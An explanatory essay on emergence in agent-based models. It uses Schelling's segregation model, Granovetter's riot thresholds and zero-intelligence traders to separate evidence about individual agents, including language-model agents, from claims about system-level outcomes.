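# Emergence in agent-based models: telling evidence about agents from evidence about the system

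## Agents, interactions and system-level outcomes

An agent-based model simulates many agents that follow their own rules and affect one another, so that researchers can observe how the whole population behaves. The agents may represent households, traders, drivers, animals or cells. Ecologists, epidemiologists, geographers and economists use these models, mostly for systems too complex to solve with equations. Often the population behaves in a way that nobody programmed into any single agent. Researchers then say that the outcome "emerged", meaning roughly that it arose from the agents' interactions and was not already present in the agents or their surroundings.

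A claim of emergence is about the population, so it needs population-level evidence as well as any evidence that individual agents behave well. Many recent agent-based simulations run on large language models, and their agents hold conversations, refer back to earlier events and give reasons for what they do. This makes it easy to mistake convincing agents for a convincing society.

### The parts of a model

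Macal (2018) lists three elements of a typical agent-based model: the agents, the relationships through which they interact, and the environment. An agent has attributes, such as a group, an opinion or a bank balance, and a rule that turns what it observes into an action. The relationships determine who can affect whom. An agent may be affected by those on adjacent squares of a grid, by the accounts it follows on a social network, or by every other agent in a market. The environment is whatever else the agents act in or draw on, from streets to news. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* that agents can also affect one another indirectly through the environment, for example when one agent uses up a resource before another reaches it.

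The interaction structure is easy to overlook, but it limits how the results can be explained. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 Twitter users, 300 of them run by a language model and 700 following simple opinion formulas. Influence runs only from the 300 to the 700, so no pattern in that population can come from the 700 persuading the 300.

Time usually passes in steps. At each step the program goes through the agents in some order, and each one observes, decides and acts. A run is one complete execution from its starting conditions. Starting positions, the order of moves and often the rules involve chance, so two runs of the same model can end differently. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, warn that too few runs, or informal comparisons between them, can leave a conclusion statistically weak.

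The outcome measure comes last. It calculates a number from the state of the whole population, such as the share of people infected or the share using a particular word for a thing. A system-level outcome is a quantity or pattern defined on the whole population.

### Schelling's households

The best-known example, from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), needs no computer. Schelling scattered two kinds of counters at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stands for a household from one of two groups, and its neighbours are the households in the eight surrounding squares. A household is content if at least half of its neighbours belong to its own group. Discontented households take turns moving to the nearest vacant square where they would be content, with distance counted in horizontal and vertical steps.

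A four-by-four board is small enough to follow by eye. It holds six A households and six B households, and dots mark the vacant squares.

```
Before          After four moves

A B . A         A A B .
A A B B         A A B B
. B A B         . A . B
A . B .         A . B B
```

Five households on the left-hand board are discontented, and they take turns in reading order. The B in the top row has one B among its four neighbours, so it moves one square to the right, where two of its four neighbours are Bs. That leaves the A in the top right corner with only Bs around it, so it moves two squares left, into the gap. In the third row, the B in the second column has two vacant squares beside it, but neither has enough Bs nearby, so it moves to the bottom right corner. The A to its right then moves into the square that B vacated. The A in the bottom left corner had no A next to it at the start, but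 it now has one diagonally above it, so it is content and stays. No household now wants to move.

For a segregation measure, Schelling suggested the average proportion of like neighbours. If household $i$ has $n_i$ neighbours, of whom $l_i$ belong to its own group, and the board holds $N$ households, then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{l_i}{n_i}$$

In reading order, the twelve shares on the left-hand board are 2/3, 1/4, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 4/7, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 3/4, 0 and 2/3, which average 0.41. On the right-hand board they are 1, 3/5, 1/2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 1, 3/5, 1, 1, 2/3 and 1, which average 0.79. Every household had at least one neighbour from the other group at the start, but after four moves half of them have none.

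The average share of like neighbours, 0.79, is a property of the board, not of any household. Each of the twelve households has a group, a position and a threshold of one half, and 0.79 appears in none of their rules. The average also does not show what happened to each household. While it nearly doubled, the share for the B in the second row, third column, fell from 4/7 to 1/2, although that household never moved. The A at the left end of the same row never moved either, and its share rose from 1/2 to 1 purely because of what others did.

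Schelling's larger board behaved in much the same way. At the start, one group had on average 53% like neighbours and the other 46%, about what a random scatter gives. Once every household was content, the averages were about 83% and 80%, and the share of households with no neighbour from the other group had risen from about 10% to about 40%. When he replayed the same starting board with a different order of moves, the final map was different, and two-thirds of the households had no neighbour from the other group. He found that the order of moves strongly affected the particular outcome but had little effect on its general character. He did this by hand on a few boards, and he cautioned that the numbers describe an artificial checkerboard and probably have no counterpart in a real city.

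In Schelling's model, a modest change in the households' rule made a large change in the pattern on the board. When households asked for about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, there were fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, compared with four or more when they asked for half. In another variation, households wanted three neighbours of their own group and did not care about the other group, but the board still separated about as much as before. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from aggregate patterns.

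### Putting a language model in place of the rule

In a generative agent-based model, a large language model drives the agents in place of coded rules. Blando and colleagues made about the smallest such change possible to Schelling's model. In the ordinary code, a household counts the neighbours of its own type, divides by the number of neighbours and compares the result with a threshold. If the result is too low, the program moves the household to a vacant square (in this version a random one). Blando and colleagues gave the language model only the counting, and only for one household. Under a standing instruction, the language model plays a simulated individual with a passion for blue, or for red. The program then supplies one sentence per neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". For each sentence, the language model has to call one of two functions, which add one to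 the count of similar or of different neighbours. The original code still does the division, the comparison and the move, so the language model cannot move any household or decide directly whether its own is content.

Most generative models leave much more than counting to the language model. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding program that keeps track of the agent's state. At each step the harness describes the agent's situation in a prompt, sends it to the language model, converts the reply into a permitted action and updates the simulated world. In Zhang and colleagues' Twitter simulation, the prompt for each of the 300 influential users combines a persona, a timeline of recent posts and a memory, and the language model must choose to post, retweet, reply, like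 or do nothing.

The persona describes who the agent is. Without it, agents that run on the same language model differ only in their situation. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything the agent should remember has to go back into the prompt as its memory. For the Twitter users, this memory consists of the real person's past tweets. In Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters, the program stores each character's experiences, retrieves the relevant ones and from time to time has the language model summarise them.

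In at least one test, these additions changed the population less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues ran Schelling's model with language-model households. When the prompt contained only the numbers that the coded rule uses, every household was satisfied by step 12, and the run followed the same course as the coded version. A richer prompt described the neighbourhood in words and gave the household a cost of moving, some patience and a degree of confidence in staying put. These households moved less readily and took until step 18 to reach the same fully segregated pattern. This is limited evidence, since Schelling's model is simple and its agents choose only between moving and staying.

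A language model has been trained on text about cities, prejudice and house-hunting, and very likely about Schelling's model itself, whereas a coded household contains only its rule.

### Three statements that need different evidence

Reports on simulations tend to conflate three statements. This section explains each one using the example of Schelling's households and gives a piece of evidence that would support it.

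1. The agents work as intended. Given a range of test neighbourhoods, a household stays or moves in each case as its rule or persona requires.
2. The population shows a pattern. Over many runs from random starting boards, the average share of like neighbours rises from about one half to about four-fifths.
3. The interactions produced the pattern. When the same households move just as often but pick vacant squares without regard to who lives nearby, the average share stays close to where it started.

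None of these follows from the one before it. Households that demand a third of like neighbours can follow their rule perfectly and leave the board only slightly segregated. A strongly segregated map need not come from households reacting to one another. Schelling set aside two other causes, organised exclusion and sorting by income, and remarked that if blacks happened to be Baptists and whites Methodists, the two would be apart on Sunday mornings whether they meant to be or not.

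Blando and colleagues are unusually careful to separate tests of the agent from the comparison of populations. They first tested the counting task on its own with four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of language models small enough to run on a laptop. The two smaller models picked wrong functions or got stuck, but the two larger ones made no mistakes, which is evidence that the agent works. They then put one of the larger models into the full simulation and ran this version and the original 20 times each. In both versions, the share of contented households rose from about 0.65 to about 1.0 within 60 steps, with no statistically significant difference between them.

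That second result is sound but limited, and any other result would have been surprising. One household out of roughly 320 had changed, it counted correctly, and the estimates had confidence intervals up to 0.1 wide. The comparison provides little evidence about a board on which every household runs on a language model. Neither exercise shows whether interaction produced the pattern, which Blando and colleagues did not set out to test.

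People who use simulations to inform decisions can choose the wrong remedy if they mistake the cause of a simulated outcome. Zhang and colleagues apply their system to segregation in Chicago, with 19,235 simulated households, and to the public purchasing of drugs. If a simulated city segregates because households respond to their neighbours, changing who lives next to whom early on might alter the result. If it segregates because the program placed households by income, that change would do little, and housing costs would be the thing to look at. Both simulations could produce the same map, with equally believable residents. Similarly, simulated market prices may fall together because traders copy one another or because every trader received the same bad news, and a rule against copying helps only in the first case. Van Duijn and colleagues advise treating such simulations as sources of hypotheses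 and as pre-tests, not as substitutes for field experiments.

Groups of AI agents are a somewhat different case because the simulated population may closely resemble the real one. Van Duijn and colleagues report experiments in which groups of language-model agents developed strong collective biases although the agents seemed unbiased individually. A developer who tested these agents only one at a time would release the group without noticing the bias. A developer could also make the opposite error and attribute to interaction a habit that every agent already has from its training. The group will show that habit with no interaction at all, and redesigning how the agents communicate will not remove it.

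## Deciding what counts as an emergent outcome

Emergence has no single accepted definition, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). People who build simulations use several definitions, and these can give opposite verdicts on the same population. Four cases bring out the differences:

- A flock. Each simulated bird steers away from birds that are too close, matches the average heading of those nearby and moves towards their average position. The birds form a flock that parts at an obstacle and closes again behind it.
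- Segregation in Schelling's model, measured by the average share of like neighbours.
- An average opinion. A thousand agents each rate a new tax from 0 to 10 without seeing anyone else's rating, and the average is 6.2.
- Instructed polarisation. Half of a group of language-model agents have prompts telling them to favour one party and distrust supporters of the other, and the other half have the reverse. They talk for a while and end up as two hostile camps.

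### Outcomes that only a simulation can derive

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, starts from the common idea that an emergent phenomenon depends on underlying processes yet is somehow autonomous from them. Because this can sound like getting something from nothing, Bedau gives the autonomy a modest meaning. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived, but only by simulation, from the starting state, the rule by which the system's parts change, and everything that later reaches the system from outside. Simulation here means applying the rule step by step.

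His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. A row of three live cells turns into a column of three and then back into a row, so we can tell that it will be a row at step 1,000 without working through the steps in between. But the R pentomino, a shape of five live cells, grows irregularly and throws off small shapes that travel away across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, and it turns out to settle down after 1,103 steps.

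For Bedau, whether an outcome is weakly emergent depends on whether a derivation shorter than simulation exists, not on whether anyone has found one. Even a much faster calculator would have to simulate a weakly emergent outcome. The criterion is therefore objective but hard to apply, because one can rarely prove that no shorter derivation exists. Dessalles, Ferber and Phan (2008), in *Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science*, object that the need for simulation may be temporary, because someone may later find a formal explanation. On Bedau's terms, such a discovery would show that the outcome had never been weakly emergent.

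A result can be partly derivable, as in Schelling's model. If a run ends with every household content, each has a share of like neighbours of at least one half, so the average must be at least one half too. This floor follows from the rule alone. But the average on Schelling's board ended at about 0.8, which can't be derived from this argument, so he had to play the moves to find it.

One gap in Bedau's definition, as a test for agent-based models, is that it does not require a pattern. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the system's states must also be compressible, meaning that they can be described more briefly than by listing them in full. Without a condition like this, a meaningless jumble would count as emergent if producing it required a simulation.

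The definition's other gap, which is more serious here, is that it does not require agents to interact. Bedau counts chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow rapidly, as one source of weak emergence, and a chaotic system can consist of a single part. If each of the thousand agents revised its rating of the tax every day by its own chaotic formula, without consulting anyone, finding the exact average on day 200 would require running all thousand formulas. Language-model agents raise the same problem even without chaos, because nobody can work out a model's answer from its prompt without running it. Taken literally, the definition might therefore count an average opinion as emergent even if the agents never interacted.

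### Growing the outcome from local rules

Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, is more interested in explaining how the local interactions of many different agents, with nobody directing them, could generate a given regularity. To do this, a modeller places agents in an environment, lets them interact by simple rules and checks whether the regularity appears. Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence," which he applies only to questions about how a pattern forms. A proof that a pattern is an equilibrium may explain why it lasts, but not how a population reached it.

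Under the motto, rules that fail to generate a pattern do not explain it, but rules that succeed are only a candidate explanation, and possibly a poor one. Epstein's example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by filling in the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how any fern grows. When several sets of rules generate the same pattern equally well, he wants evidence about individuals, perhaps from a psychology laboratory, to choose between them.

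A model's failure to reproduce an outcome can also be informative. Epstein and his colleagues simulated the Anasazi of Long House Valley in Arizona, who vanished from the valley around 1300. They placed simulated households where the real ones had been in the year 800 and gave them rules that depended only on the environment. The simulated population crashed around 1300 but did not disappear. One interpretation is that the valley could still have supported people, and that institutions or culture played a part in the Anasazi's departure.

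A model is generatively sufficient for a phenomenon if it can reproduce it, whether or not by the real mechanism. The agents with partisan prompts very reliably produce two hostile camps, so their prompts are sufficient, but that alone doesn't make the camps emergent. Epstein and Robert Axtell had earlier defined emergence more strictly, as "stable macroscopic patterns arising from local interaction of agents". The flock and Schelling's segregation meet this definition. The average opinion does not, because no interaction took place, and neither do the two camps if they were already there before anyone spoke.

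### Why simulations do not need strong emergence

By 1999 Epstein doubted whether modellers should use the word "emergence", because of its history. Samuel Alexander, one of the British philosophers who made emergence a doctrine in the 1920s, held that emergent qualities cannot be explained. C. D. Broad held that nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations.

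Epstein points out that no simulated outcome can be emergent in Broad's sense, because Broad's emergent properties are those that nobody could deduce. Every run of a program amounts to a logical deduction of its results from the code and the inputs. This is true even of models that involve chance, since a computer produces its random numbers by a deterministic procedure.

Philosophers still defend a related idea, strong emergence. In the version that Bedau criticises, a whole has a property that none of its parts has, and this property acts directly on the parts without this reducing to the parts acting on one another. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and finds hardly any science that uses it. Whether or not strong emergence exists in nature, it does not occur in a simulation, where anything that happens to a simulated household results from the program running some agent's rule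 or updating the environment. The average share of like neighbours cannot make a household move unless some line of code reads that average and passes it on.

### Agents that notice the pattern

Some models include code that gives agents information about the whole population. For example, a program could calculate the average share of like neighbours after every step and report it to all households, some of which might then decide to leave. According to Dessalles and colleagues, the sociologist Nigel Gilbert uses the term "immergence" for cases where a structure that arose in the population changes what the agents do. Citing Cristiano Castelfranchi, they associate this influence mainly, though not only, with cognitive agents. It can work through what agents perceive and believe, or through the structure of their social surroundings.

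A language-model agent on a simulated social network can read that most people have switched to a new word, remark on it and switch for that reason, whereas the households in Schelling's model are never given the average for the board. This influence makes the population behave differently, but it is not strong emergence, since it runs through an ordinary measurement and message.

The published figure then becomes another way for agents to affect one another, so anyone who wants to see the population without interaction has to remove it as well. The agents' reaction to the figure is part of their interaction if the program calculates the figure from what they have done, but not if the modeller typed it in, because they are then reacting to the modeller's input.

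### Surprise

Many people call an outcome emergent when they did not expect it. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) turns this into a test with three conditions. First, a designer builds the system by describing local interactions in one language. Second, an observer who knows the design fully uses a different language, such as one of nests and flocks, to describe what the running system does. Third, the observer finds the causal link between the two descriptions non-obvious and is surprised.

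They applied the label to a colony of simulated wasps, which build strikingly realistic nests by placing each brick according to the bricks around them. They also applied it to Langton's ant, which walks over a grid of black and white cells, repainting each cell it lands on and turning left or right depending on the cell's colour. The ant eventually builds a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely. The ant is alone on its grid, so this test, like Bedau's definition, does not require agents to interact with one another.

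The robotics researcher Luc Steels called a robot's wall-following behaviour emergent because nothing in the robot senses or uses the idea of keeping an equal distance from a wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed. They answered that the robot has one behaviour for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, and that anyone who knows this can easily work out that it will follow walls.

Flocking is the most awkward example in "Design, Observation, Surprise! A Test of Emergence". The paper considers it a clear case of emergence when it first appeared in 1987, but suggests that it may no longer pass the test, even though the birds' rules haven't changed, because the technique is now so common in computer graphics that it surprises nobody. Epstein and Axtell had already asked "Surprising to whom?" about definitions of emergence that rely on surprise.

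The test is still stricter than it sounds, because the observer has to know the design. Someone who is surprised by the two hostile camps but hasn't read the prompts does not qualify. Ronald and colleagues also mention a variant that includes the observer's expectations in the test. Writing these down before a run is good practice whether or not surprise is a good criterion, since it prevents a modeller from deciding afterwards that the result was remarkable.

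### Emergent and imposed results

Ecologists came to the subject after their agent-based models, which they usually call individual-based models, had proved less useful than they had hoped. In *Concepts from complex adaptive systems as a framework for individual-based modelling*, Railsback (2001) partly blamed what he called imposed responses, rules that force the model to reproduce field observations.

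One of his examples is a model that requires every trout to hold a feeding territory, because stream trout often do. The model will then show territorial trout under all conditions, including in winter, during floods and where food is patchy, when real trout behave differently. Another is a model that uses a population's observed death rate as each animal's probability of dying. It gets the total number of deaths right because the modeller put that rate in, but the risks it gives individual animals may be wrong. If half of a population starves, a dominant minority may have been in little danger while the rest faced a high risk that fell as competitors died, so few animals, if any, may ever have had a 50% chance of starving.

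In Railsback and his colleagues' trout model, each fish chooses the habitat that gives it the best chance of surviving and growing to reproductive maturity. The food it can get depends on the other trout in the same patch. The fish move to different habitat as they grow, although no rule requires it, whereas another group's model uses a rule to produce the same shift.

Railsback's second example fits less well with the idea that emergence comes from interaction. Simulated salmon swim upstream when they detect water from the stream where they were born and downstream when they do not. At a junction they choose a branch at random, favouring the larger flow. Railsback's list of "emergent responses" includes pulses of migration up the spawning streams when flows increase. Nothing in the rules he describes lets one salmon affect another, so the fish may move together only because they all respond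 to the same water. Railsback distinguishes results that the modeller dictated from results that follow from the animals' own decisions, whether or not the animals influence one another.

This distinction is now part of a widely used standard for describing agent-based models, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details). In *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) call emergence the most important of the protocol's eleven design concepts. Under the heading "Emergence", modellers state which results arise from the agents' adaptive behaviour, and which behaviours and features of the environment produce them. They also state which results are imposed, which rules impose them, and why they designed the model that way. An emergent result should vary in complex and perhaps unpredictable ways when the agents or their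 environment change. An imposed result is relatively predictable and depends little on what the agents do.

The entry treats emergence as a matter of degree, to be assessed separately for each result. A single model can have emergent habitat use and an imposed death rate, so calling the whole model emergent is not very informative. Imposed results are not always mistakes. Railsback accepts that a model cannot derive all of an animal's behaviour from its decisions, and that some species may be so territorial by nature that a fixed rule describes them best.

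### Where the criteria disagree

| Criterion | Flock | Schelling segregation | Average opinion, no communication | Instructed polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable only by simulation | Probably yes | Probably yes for the 0.8, no for the floor of one half | No if the code fixes the opinions, possibly yes if someone has to run each agent | No, the prompts already contain it |
| Stable pattern from local interaction | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the camps exist before the conversation |
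| Design, observation and surprise | Yes in 1987, arguably not now | Yes for a newcomer, no for a specialist | No | No |
| Emergent, not imposed | Emergent | Emergent above the floor | Emergent if the agents decide for themselves, imposed if the code assigns the opinions | Imposed |
| Irreducible to the agents and their interactions (strong emergence) | No | No | No | No |

The criteria disagree most about whether the average opinion is emergent, and this case also matters most for simulations with language models. A thousand such agents may all lean towards the tax because they run on the same model. Their average opinion can be hard to derive, and the modeller may not have specified it, but it did not arise from their interaction. A criterion that counts it as emergent cannot distinguish what a society does from what its members would have done alone.

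Using surprise as the test for emergence causes different problems. A researcher's surprise can change while the simulation stays the same, and nobody else can check a report of it. A researcher who traces exactly how the households' moves add up to a segregated board will also no longer be surprised by it, so the best-understood outcomes would count as the least emergent.

Instructed polarisation, as described, fails all the criteria, but real prompts are seldom so blunt. Suppose the prompts give the agents only mild preferences, which put the two halves two points apart on a ten-point scale, and that after an hour of conversation they are six points apart. The modeller supplied the first two points, but whether the conversation caused the other four depends on how far apart the same agents would have been after an hour without it.

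### What a specified claim adds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, argues in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that people offer "emergence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. Learning that intelligence is emergent does not let anyone make new predictions about it. He suggests deleting the word from a sentence and checking whether the meaning changes. It usually does not, because nearly everything arises from something smaller.

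The objection is fair, and modellers have made much the same complaint. Ronald and colleagues remark that when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer debugs it, whereas researchers in artificial life may record "emergent behavior" without looking for the cause. Epstein thinks the idea hardly needs a special term in its modest sense of "arising from local interaction". Yudkowsky himself doesn't object to saying that something emerges from something else, provided that a specific model follows.

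"Segregation emerged" fails his test. A better version is that the board segregates because households respond to their neighbours, and that it would stay mixed if households ignored their neighbours when moving. This version specifies the outcome, the interaction and what would happen without that interaction. A second team could check it and might find it false. The claim is complete without the word "emergent", which is useful in a report only as a short label for claims of this kind.

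### Abilities that appear as language models grow

In research on language models, "emergent" often has another meaning. Krakauer and colleagues trace it to a 2022 paper by Wei and others, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. An early example was three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 1% of the problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers have disputed how sudden such jumps are, since some become gradual when partly correct answers earn credit. Other authors use the word for any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have.

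Claims about emergent abilities in language models compare single models of different sizes and involve no population of agents. If a language model has an emergent ability to negotiate, that is evidence about the agents in any simulation that uses the model. It does not show that a market of such negotiators would produce an emergent price.

Krakauer and colleagues want "emergence" used more strictly for language models too. They argue that, at a minimum, a few coarse variables must be enough to predict a system's behavior without tracking its small parts, as pressure and total mass are for a fluid. They add that a large-scale property never establishes emergence on its own, and that a claim of emergence must also describe the local mechanism.

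"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes two kinds of emergence, and the distinction is useful for agent-based models. In "knowledge-out" emergence, found in physics and chemistry, simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure. In "knowledge-in" emergence, found in systems that learn or evolve, the parts absorb much of the structure from a complex environment. The paper places language models in the second group, whereas Schelling's households are close to the first.

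### The working definition

The most useful definition for judging a claim about a simulation combines two of these criteria. Under this definition, a system-level outcome is emergent if it arises from the agents' interactions and was not written into the agents or the environment. An outcome is imposed if the code, prompt or environment fixes it in advance.

The interaction requirement comes from Epstein and Axtell. The flock and Schelling's segregation meet it, but the average opinion and Langton's solitary ant do not, and neither do the salmon pulses unless the fish turn out to influence one another. Interaction through the environment counts, as when one trout eats food that another would have found. Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Emergence* makes a similar distinction using a brick wall, which is hard because its bricks and mortar are hard, not because they interact.

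The second half comes from Railsback and concerns the outcome, not the rules. Every agent-based model gives its agents rules, including rules for how to treat each other. Epstein argues that a full description of a bee includes how it behaves towards other bees, and that the hive follows from that description. Similarly, Schelling wrote down a threshold, and segregation followed from it without being written into the model.

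This definition deliberately omits several conditions. The outcome need not surprise anyone, and it may remain emergent after someone derives it mathematically, without a simulation. Epstein quotes the political scientist Robert Axelrod as saying that in some models one can formally deduce emergent properties. Epstein and Axtell require the outcome to be stable, but this definition does not, because a market panic that lasts ten minutes can still come from traders reacting to one another. Agents may notice the outcome and respond to it. An outcome can also be emergent in a simulation whose mechanism doesn't exist in the real world.

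The definition is hardest to apply to language models, because researchers can't read what training has put into them the way they can read what a modeller wrote into a coded agent's program.

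## Why findings about single agents do not settle claims about the system

Since researchers cannot read a language model's rules directly, they test the agents that run on it. They interview the agents, give them questionnaires, compare their choices with real people's, or ask judges to rate how believable their behaviour looks. An agent that passes such tests acts roughly as intended in the situations tested. In a simulation, though, the other agents and the environment create the situations it faces, and a test of one agent leaves them out.

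### What the agents' rules leave open

The outcome $Y$ of a run depends on at least four things:

$$Y = f(R, G, O, x_0)$$

Here $R$ stands for the agents' rules, $G$ for who can affect whom, $O$ for the order of events and $x_0$ for the starting state. Any of these can involve chance. Even perfect evidence about the agents establishes only $R$. If the outcome $Y$ also depends on $G$, $O$ or $x_0$, that evidence cannot show which of several possible outcomes will occur.

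Agents that follow the same rule can produce different outcomes depending on the starting conditions, who can see whom, and the order in which they act. Suppose each agent signs a petition as soon as it sees one signature. If nobody has signed at the start, nobody ever will, but a single initial signature leads everyone to sign. If the population is split into two halves that cannot see each other, that signature leads only one half to sign. Order matters when two agents have different words for the same thing and each adopts any word it hears. Whichever agent speaks first determines the word both will use.

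Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, see the same problem in simulations built on language models. They argue that researchers often assume that putting convincing agents in a network will produce a realistic society. But the results can depend mostly on the interaction protocol, the scheduling and the information that agents start with, which developers often treat as implementation details. They add that a different moderation policy or recommendation algorithm can change what a population does even if every individual's preferences stay the same.

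### A hundred people in a square

The classic demonstration is a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must join a riot before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

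If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds have 99 of their 100 people in common, and the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A survey would find no meaningful difference between them.

The calculation behind this is short. Let $r(t)$ be the proportion rioting at time $t$, and let $F(x)$ be the proportion of people whose threshold is at most $x$. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins at the next step, so

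$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. In the original crowd, $F(0) = 0.01$, $F(0.01) = 0.02$, and so on up to 1. In the altered crowd, $F(0)$ and $F(0.01)$ are both 0.01, so the process stops there.

The effect also occurs when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25 and varied only their spread. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just past that point, it jumped to nearly 100.

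Granovetter then kept the thresholds fixed and changed who influenced whom, by letting friends count for more than strangers. Suppose that friends count double, and that someone with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people rioting. If 15 of this person's 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. When he simulated random friendships in the crowd where everyone would otherwise riot, the most common result under most settings was a single rioter. In the altered crowd, friendships made little difference, and the number of rioters rarely exceeded five to ten.

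One objection is that real people do not follow thresholds so exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the strict thresholds with probabilities and let people leave the riot after joining. People went against their threshold about 3% of the time on average, mostly when the number of rioters was close to it. With strict thresholds, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds drawn from the bell-shaped distribution at its critical spread, and in the rest the riot died out. With the small errors, crowds of 100 all reached full participation within about 25 steps, because somebody eventually joined before their threshold was met and the riot could spread past a gap in the thresholds. Crowds of ten remained hard to predict.

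This finding weakens the idea that a large crowd's behaviour depends on one person, but it creates another difficulty for anyone testing agents. An agent that follows its rule 97% of the time would pass most tests, yet the remaining 3% determined whether a quarter of these crowds rioted or all of them did.

### The atomistic and ecological fallacies

In social science, the atomistic fallacy is drawing a conclusion about a group from data about individuals, without evidence that the conclusion carries over. It is a form of the fallacy of composition, the assumption that a whole has whatever properties its parts have. An example is predicting that the crowd whose members are more willing to riot will be the one that riots. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of one, meaning that each person will join once one other person has. These people are on average far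 more willing to riot than Granovetter's original crowd, but no riot starts because nobody will go first. Similarly, language-model agents that individually seem unbiased can form a biased group.

The ecological fallacy is the reverse error of drawing a conclusion about individuals from data about their group. Granovetter imagines newspapers calling his first crowd "a crowd of radicals" and describing the second as a group of solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker. Both reports would attribute the difference between the crowds to the people in them, when it comes almost entirely from how their decisions combined.

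Granovetter argues that knowing people's norms, preferences and motives is usually necessary but not sufficient for explaining a collective outcome, because one also needs a model of how these interact and add up.

In simulation research, the atomistic fallacy is to treat believable agents as evidence of a realistic society. The ecological fallacy is to conclude from a match with a real population's totals that the agents decide as people do. This second error is easier to overlook because comparing a simulation with population data is otherwise good practice.

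### Traders who bid at random

A well-known market simulation shows that a good collective result may reveal little about individuals. In a continuous double auction, buyers can call out bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an asking price. Laboratory markets of this kind settle quickly near the price at which supply equals demand. Economists had generally credited this to traders trying to maximise profits.

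*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested that explanation using traders that did not try to make a profit. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Each market had 12 traders, some buyers and the rest sellers. The experimenters gave every buyer a private value for each unit and every seller a private cost. A buyer earned the value minus the price, and a seller earned the price minus the cost.

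Efficiency is the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total possible. Suppose two buyers value a unit at \$10 and \$6, and two sellers have costs of \$2 and \$8. The best arrangement is a single trade between the \$10 buyer and the \$2 seller, which yields \$8. If the \$6 buyer reaches the \$2 seller first and the \$10 buyer then trades with the \$8 seller, the two trades yield \$4 and \$2. The total is \$6, so efficiency is only 75% even though no trader lost money.

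Gode and Sunder compared three populations. One consisted of business students. Another consisted of programs that picked any price from 1 to 200 with equal probability. The programs in the third also picked at random, but a buyer never bid more than its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Gode and Sunder called both kinds of program zero-intelligence traders, since they had no memory, learned nothing and pursued no strategy. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies, in per cent, for five combinations of supply and demand:

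| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses possible | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Students | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The random traders who could not make a loss came within about a percentage point of the students in four markets and beat them by seven points in the fifth. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he and Gode spent months looking for the error in their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

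In the auction, a buyer with a high value draws bids from a wider range, so they tend to bid higher and trade early. A seller with a low cost likewise tends to ask for less and trade early. As these traders finish, the range of prices that the remaining traders can agree on narrows towards the equilibrium. Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's discipline, not the traders' intelligence or motivation, was the main cause of the high efficiency.

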